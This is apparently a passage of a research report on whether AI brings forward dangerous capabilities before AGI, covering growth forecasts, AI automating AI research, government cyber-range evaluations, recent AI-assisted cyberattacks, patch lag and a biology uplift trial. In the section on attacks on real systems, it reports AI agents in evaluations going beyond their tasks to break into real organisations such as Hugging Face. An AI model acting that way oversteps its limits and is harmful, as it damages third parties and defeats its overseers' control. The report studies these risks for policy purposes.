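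Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) offer a further reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, with a model in which richer economies pay for more research and advances in one field help others. In this model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce runaway growth within six years. Much of the argument depends on automation spreading fast enough, because a bottleneck is by definition a task that nobody has managed to automate yet.

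AI researchers as a group have been divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance that explosive progress would come within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance that it would come within thirty.

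Average progress across all technology is an imperfect measure of how soon dangerous inventions would arrive. If mathematics and software advance quickly while medicine stalls, a century of average progress could include many new cyberattacks and no new pathogens. The reply that slow fields needn't hold back the average is a good defence of the forecast, but it is little help in predicting when any particular weapon would arrive.

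### Faster technology and slower decisions

Even if experiments turn out not to be much of an obstacle, the people who have to respond to new technology won't speed up tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The first nuclear test comes around 200 days after the discovery of fission, instead of almost seven years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

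If everything had sped up equally, history would have taken the same path in less time. But human thought, elections and treaty negotiations don't speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century with the usual amount of invention in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

If dangerous capabilities arrive ten times as fast and the defence lag (the time between a capability's arrival and a defence against it) does not change, ten times as many will be undefended at any time. AI could shorten the lag by designing defences and advising governments, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions and institutional schedules to still limit how short it can get. They think a technology explosion would significantly raise the risk of global catastrophe per year for many years. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall,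 and whether it would raise the total risk over a longer period is a separate question.

Their examples of destructive technologies include engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals, machines that build things atom by atom, and drone swarms. They think drones may favour offence because a swarm costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. That was reasonable in early 2025, but the cheap interceptors Ukraine has since deployed make it doubtful as a general rule.

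Some critics doubt that new technology will affect the world so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades, because companies have to turn an invention into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Recent surveys give this view some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

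MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a lag of a few years between research and its effects would delay a century of progress in a decade, but not prevent it. That seems right if the lag is fixed, but less so if it grows because inventions arrive faster than organisations can adopt them.

Slow adoption is less reassuring for weapons than for the economy. An attack may need only one group to adopt a new method, while protecting against it may require every hospital or company to adopt a defence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, attackers who can work in small teams might gain from AI sooner than the people they attack. Weapons that matter only in large numbers, such as the drones in Ukraine, are different because anyone who wants to use them must first build the factories.

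### How little of the speed-up comes before parity

The forecast concerns the decade *after* AI effort matches human effort. By then AI would be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, so parity should fall close to the arrival of AGI, when the pre-AGI window ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate their 300 years by assuming "no effect on technology previous to human-AI parity". They assume this for simplicity and don't argue for it, so their result can't be evidence about the years before parity.

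Their growth rates still give a rough picture of those years. The following figures, which are not theirs, assume that AI effort grew at the same rate before parity as after it, and that stepping on toes works as in the formula. The last column gives the total additional progress due to AI before parity, expressed as time at the ordinary pace.

| Growth in AI effort | AI effort reaches 1% of human effort | AI effort reaches 10% | Extra progress before parity |
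|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year | 1.4 years before parity | 0.7 years before | under 3 months |
| 5-fold a year | 2.9 years before | 1.4 years before | about 5 months |
| 2-fold a year | 6.6 years before | 3.3 years before | about 1 year |

When AI effort is 10 per cent of human effort, technology advances only about 7 per cent faster than usual. At parity, when the two are equal, it advances about 68 per cent faster. The rapid growth in AI effort that speeds up progress so much after parity also shortens the period before it. Even if AI effort only doubled each year, the world would have gained about one extra year of progress by parity. So the general forecast, taken at face value, gives little support to the claim that dangerous inventions arrive much faster *before* AGI.

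The main way the claim about the years before AGI could still be true is if AI becomes strong early in particular fields. Suppose AI effort in one field matches human effort there two years before it does so in research as a whole, and keeps growing five-fold a year. By the time AI matches human effort overall, that field would have 25 times as much AI effort as human effort, and its pace would be more than ten times what it was, before allowing for fishing out. One such field would barely change the average, but it could be enough to make the claim true if the field were computer security or the design of pathogens.

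AlphaFold made one step in biology much faster, but the steps around it did not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. They also acknowledge that it mainly gives a protein's final shape, and that experiments reveal details important for developing drugs.

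MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some destructive technologies could appear before superintelligence can help manage them. But they expect nanotechnology, one of Joy's three worries, to come late in the intelligence explosion. Other weapons that concern them could arrive after AGI but before superintelligence, which would put them outside the period this report considers.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

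An early lead would matter most in AI research, because faster progress there would bring forward progress in everything else. The best-known general measure of AI's ability to do such work is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in 2024. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

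MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months. The increase from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 is about four doublings in fourteen months, or one every three to four months, so the rate they cited has, if anything, proved too slow.

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace a researcher for 12 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with a clear measure of success, whereas researchers have to choose which problem to work on and may wait days for a result. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had thought it not unreasonable to expect horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's existing tasks could not have confirmed them.

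Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The increase is striking, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A 26 per cent share also need not mean a large gain in speed. If researchers handed over 26 per cent of their work and spent the time they saved on the rest, they would get through about 35 per cent more. They would gain less if they spent that time waiting for experiments to finish, and could gain more if AI took on useful projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

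Other measures of the gain differ widely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Anthropic, up from under 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues list an eightfold rise in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day, a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold there, and gains of 1.4-fold to twofold in METR's survey of technical workers. Lines of code are the easiest of these measures to count, but they are probably the weakest indicator of scientific progress.

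### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This requires better AI to raise research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by 6.5 points. They also assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 6.5-point rise must therefore multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15 per cent per point. They put the actual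 gain at around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

The calculation is very rough, as they acknowledge, and the threshold is sensitive to their choice of data. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent and reverses the conclusion. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding rose 100-fold within six months. If this means that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises. We can conclude only that the feedback may be near the critical level.

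In an informal note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors similarly caution that the calibration is "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Watching the pace of progress might not reveal one in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development rather like an epidemic, with a number that determines whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. That number can pass the critical value before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number stays below that value, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

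Some of the best-known figures in AI consider the possibility serious enough for governments to prepare for. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote a paper that GovAI published in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Clark also signed it, in a personal capacity. They argue that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. Years of AI progress might then fit into months. One danger they describe is that AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, possibly leading to AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on critical infrastructure.

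According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), they also say that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent such an explosion. The paper shows that people with inside knowledge of the leading companies take the scenario seriously. It is weaker as independent evidence because some of its main figures come from those companies.

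Even an explosion in AI research might not spread evenly to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a laboratory. They expect a narrow acceleration to reach tasks where a computer can quickly check an answer, including many parts of mathematics and much of programming. Trying to break into a computer system often gives similarly quick feedback, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, whereas trying to make a pathogen more dangerous requires a laboratory and weeks of waiting. If AI does speed up some dangerous research well before AGI, it is therefore most likely to do so first in software.

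## Cyberattack: the capability measured most closely

Cyberattack is the best available test of whether AI speeds up dangerous capabilities before AGI, because researchers have measured both what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. There are also good reasons to expect AI to improve at cyberattack early. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that the work is digital, so AI can generate its own training data by running experiments or by playing attacker and defender against itself. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that a computer can often check automatically, and at large scale, whether a model has found and exploited a flaw. This suits reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and learn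 best from tasks with checkable results.

An attacker also does not have to build anything physical. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a program that can break into a network costs almost nothing to copy. The main remaining expense is the computing power to run it.

Defenders get many of the same benefits when they search their own software for flaws. Installing the fixes is much harder to automate.

### How long a task AI can complete

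The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked these skills since 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its main measure, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to complete each of its small, self-contained security tasks, using timed attempts by experts for more than a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 per cent of the time, whereas METR usually uses 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

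In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. AISI regards this as an acceleration, but some of the change could come from the choice of period. The February estimate covers only the time since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, and AISI gives no start date for the earlier one. The February figure is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on general software tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months for about the same period.

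Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. If the horizon had grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the February rate, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six.

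AISI can't turn these results into a reliable horizon, because six tasks are too few and it has timed few humans on them. It had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, partly to keep the measure usable. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too, so the test stopped working as a measure of pace just as progress seemed to speed up. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

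### Simulated attacks on whole networks

A real attack is much longer than any of these tasks. It may involve dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, the kind that runs a factory or power station, and requires seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

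AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
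| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

(AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.)

With only ten attempts, the difference between three completions and six could be partly luck. The average number of steps completed is less sensitive to luck, and it also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version's results show that a company can increase cyberattack capability without announcing a new model.

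Spending more on computing power also improves performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens per attempt and expects that more tokens would have produced better results.

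These two ranges were easy targets in several ways. Nobody was defending them, they had little of the security software that real companies use, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also deliberately added weaknesses. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### Zero Energy, a harder test

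In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a cyber range without a planted route to success. AISI built the range, a simulated company with stronger security controls, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The models had to take administrative control of the network's research section. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

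AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time and cost of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

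This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump. AISI called the rate of progress since April striking and said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, which is weaker than having evidence that it will continue. We also can't measure the size of the step between models from a range that some always solve and another never solves.

Zero Energy also differs from a real company's network. It ran automated security software, but it had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. The test also ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse.

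More importantly, a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though still no login credentials. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

The missing security team could matter a great deal. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, but the rate for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. If the newest models are still no better at hiding, an alert security team might stop many attacks that succeeded every time in Zero Energy.

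But most organisations don't have such a team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI regards its results as a lower bound, because a better set-up or human guidance could improve them.

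### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a Critical level for cyber. As OpenAI explained before it released Astra, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
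- It can devise and carry out new strategies of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. In September it said GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold.

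The seven months between these designations are at best a rough guide to the pace. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so its models may have reached that level later, making the real interval shorter. It may also have applied the Critical label early. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. However, OpenAI and Irregular may define a hardened target differently.

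Combined evidence from AISI, Irregular and OpenAI indicates that AI can now carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks, at least against networks that no one is monitoring. AI gained this capability while it still lacked many abilities that AGI would need. If the capability favours offence, this supports the claim that some offence-favouring technologies become usable before AGI.

### Attacks on real systems

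AI agents have also attacked real systems during tests, without anyone intending them to. In one of AISI's own evaluations, agents with internet access took action against real people and systems outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The best known occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the targets weren't a representative sample, but they are strong evidence that the agents' skills work outside simulations.

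Deliberate attacks followed in the autumn. The European Commission first detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had to shut down several applications, but had restored most of them by 19 November, according to WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). In late November, attackers disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare and state pensions. Canada found a breach in an export-control system on 25 November and restored the service three days later, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

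The role of AI in these attacks is uncertain. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack on the pensions department was AI-enabled. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted by itself, and that his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. The evidence in the European case is somewhat more specific, because the EU's security team reportedly detected ARTEX, a freely available system in which a language model runs much of an attack by itself.

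The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. It added that the weaknesses were not new and that attackers could do nothing with the AI tools that they couldn't do with ordinary ones. Canada's government likewise said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known, but that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

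So the attacks that governments have described look quite unlike Zero Energy, where models did original research. The attackers seem not to have needed original research, because their targets had not dealt with weaknesses they could have known about. If that is typical, slow defence currently matters more than new methods of attack.

The harm has also been limited so far. Britain kept paying benefits and pensions, and said it had no evidence of lost customer data. Canada did not say whether the attackers had stolen information. Withers cites estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide, and probably more than $1 trillion including indirect costs such as security spending. That is roughly 1 per cent of world output. A single attack in 2017, NotPetya, did more than $10 billion of damage without modern AI. Even a large rise in such losses would be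 far from the economic collapse that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation.

An attack on electricity or water supplies could do much more harm than one on a government website. The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware will very probably be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment to release them.

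The number of people who can attempt attacks is growing as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* observes that a coding agent can now write and run programs that used to require technical skill. Some novices may still struggle to install the agent, but a chatbot can help with that. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. None of this shows how much more a novice can achieve in practice. AISI's Zero Energy tests measured what models can do alone, not how much they help a human attacker.

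### The arguments for each side

In his review, Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considers how AI would affect each. He concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

Several of the defenders' advantages come from owning the network. They decide what connects to what and which software to trust, and they can watch almost anything that happens inside. They can keep backups, paper ballots and manual controls to limit the damage from a successful break-in. They can also run large AI models on their own machines, while an intruder must either use a small model or risk being noticed by sending data to a larger one elsewhere.

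Attackers also have to get past several layers of defence, and one mistake can give them away. Once a defender recognises a new technique, others can learn to block it within hours. Fear of arrest or retaliation restrains some attackers. Lohn thinks AI could weaken this restraint if it made fewer errors than human hackers, because attackers might then approve operations they now consider too risky. He is unsure whether AI would make attackers harder or easier to identify.

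Many organisations can't make good use of these advantages because they can't afford experts. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, a small firm could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do today. It might even become a harder target than a large company, since it has fewer systems to protect.

Attackers' advantages come mostly from being able to choose the weakest target, the worst moment for defenders and whichever goal turns out to be easiest, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers also need to succeed only once. If AI lets them make ten times as many attempts, defenders must cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins the same. But more attempts also give defenders more chances to trace the attackers.

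Withers accepts that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it can sift through far more activity than humans can. He gives three reasons why this might change.

One is cost, because the best results increasingly require a lot of computing power for each task. Suppose a large organisation has 5,000 systems and could test each for the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in Zero Energy. One round of tests would cost $840,000, and the organisation would have to repeat them whenever it changed its software. An attacker could try five systems for $840. This argument seems strong for systems that are unique to one organisation, but weaker for software that millions of people share, because the developer can pay for one thorough search for everyone. Prices are also falling fast, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 60 per cent less per success than GPT-6 Astra.

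Withers also worries about attacks that run from start to finish without humans. Sophisticated operations have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which he thinks helps to explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lohn adds that faster preparation could make cyberattacks useful in an invasion that lasts days, or even alongside a missile strike that lasts minutes or hours. This would matter for stability between states even if defenders sped up more than attackers, because a victim would have less warning. But an operation is only as fast as its slowest stage, so faster computing won't help much if the attacker must still wait for a particular employee to make a mistake.

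Withers's last reason is that defenders need more reliable AI than attackers do. A defender's AI that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. An attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage can accept many more errors, and can also try to deceive the defender's AI. Lohn points out that there have historically been more ways to fool more capable models.

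Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers and defenders would find the same weaknesses. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weak offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If both search at random among two million weaknesses, about 500 of the attacker's thousand will still be open, so the defender loses despite having found far more. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, none of the thousand will be open.

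The second case is probably closer to the truth when both sides use similar models, since flaws that are easy for one side to find should be easy for the other. That favours defenders, but only if they fix the flaws they find before the attacker finds them too.

### Patch lag

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is fixed. The developer has to write, test and release a fix (a patch), and then every user has to install it. Attackers can learn from a published patch that older versions have a flaw, so users are exposed if they take longer to install the patch than attackers take to prepare an attack.

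The following figures are invented, but they show how faster attackers would affect different kinds of system.

| System | Time to install a patch | Exposure if attackers need 30 days | Exposure if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 2 days | none | 1 day |
| Hospital server | 45 days | 15 days | 44 days |
| Industrial control system | 365 days | 335 days | 364 days |

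The browser remains fairly safe. The hospital's exposure almost triples, and it would have to install patches within 16 days to be as safe as before. The control system's exposure hardly changes, because attackers already had most of a year to use the flaw. For such systems, the greater danger from AI is that many more people might learn to attack them.

Delays of this length are realistic. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months later, yet the attack still disrupted hospitals across Britain. Many victims could have avoided it by installing the free update.

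Organisations often have good reasons to delay installing updates. An update may require a restart, and a hospital or power station can't always stop for one. A bad update can also do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted many other industries. Attackers have less to worry about, since a failed attempt usually does them little harm.

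Lohn nevertheless thinks patching is often much slower than it needs to be, and that AI could help by testing updates and working through the backlog. Since attackers are already fast, defenders may have more room to improve. He notes that some delays would remain, because users will tolerate only so many restarts and in some organisations a manager has to approve each change.

The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. It also tells them to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. Haigh acknowledged that this advice is more urgent but not new. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can uncover.

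Until someone publishes a patch, whoever searches for flaws first has the advantage. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Software developers can get a head start if they receive the strongest models before attackers do. This is one reason OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). For a phone or a browser, one search and one patch can protect everyone within days. AI could well make such software safer than it is now.

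Running the same search on an old control system gives defenders a list of flaws that they can't fix for months or years, and attackers with a similar model can produce much the same list. AI may therefore favour defence on a phone and offence in a water treatment plant.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders later, is only partly reassuring about cyberattacks. In their model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, it stays open until the last important user has installed the patch, so defenders could find nearly every flaw and still be exposed. Lohn also expects AI to increase the amount of software people write, which would introduce new flaws.

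The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this account, since they mostly used known weaknesses in systems that had not yet been secured. We can't tell from them which side is gaining overall, because the news covers breaches, such as a ministry's, but not the flaws that developers fix in time.

For the systems that are hardest to update, though, the difference in pace is very large. If a water company needs three years to replace its control systems, and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, AI will be able to complete tasks about 200 times as long by the time the new equipment is running.

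## Biological weapons and mirror bacteria

Many writers think biology favours offence because pathogens copy themselves. An attacker needs to make only enough of a contagious pathogen to start an outbreak, while a defender must develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, it reaches about 100,000 cases after a month and 100 million after two, unless people change their behaviour. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their Covid-19 vaccine unusually fast, but its first approval came almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

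Biological attacks have been inexpensive only for the few people able to carry them out. Most states have also had reason to fear that a disease would spread back to them, and small groups with less to lose have usually lacked the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and apparently made nobody ill, partly because its strain was harmless.

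AI could change this by helping more people do what experts can already do. It could also enable weapons that no expert can make today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that wider access would not require any advance in biology. AI would only have to reduce the expertise needed to use existing methods.

### What AI added for beginners in 2025

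Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the best test so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with safety filters turned off.

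In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around expected rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. Some benefit is more likely than none, because the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. For the core tasks together, the top of the interval is 2.35. At that value, if 6.6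 per cent of people succeed without AI, about 16 per cent would succeed with it.

A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and combine the separate steps into one project, none of which the trial included. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI. Many participants did not use it fully. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so not all were complete outsiders.

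### Whether newer models would help more

The trial can't show how much 2026 models would help. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial notes that companies released four new leading models while it was running. He proposes running a trial every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he says that staff are harder to find than money.

Wrong advice from the models partly explains the disappointing result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reanalysed one task. Participants had to choose which of the supplied materials to combine, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and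 method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) finished the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial would likely find a larger effect. But good advice alone probably would not bring everyone up to 41 per cent, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work.

Biologists disagree about how much the need for this practical skill protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, argues that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55 per cent of the internet group kept cells alive and growing, many more than the researchers had expected. But very few of that group completed the whole sequence.

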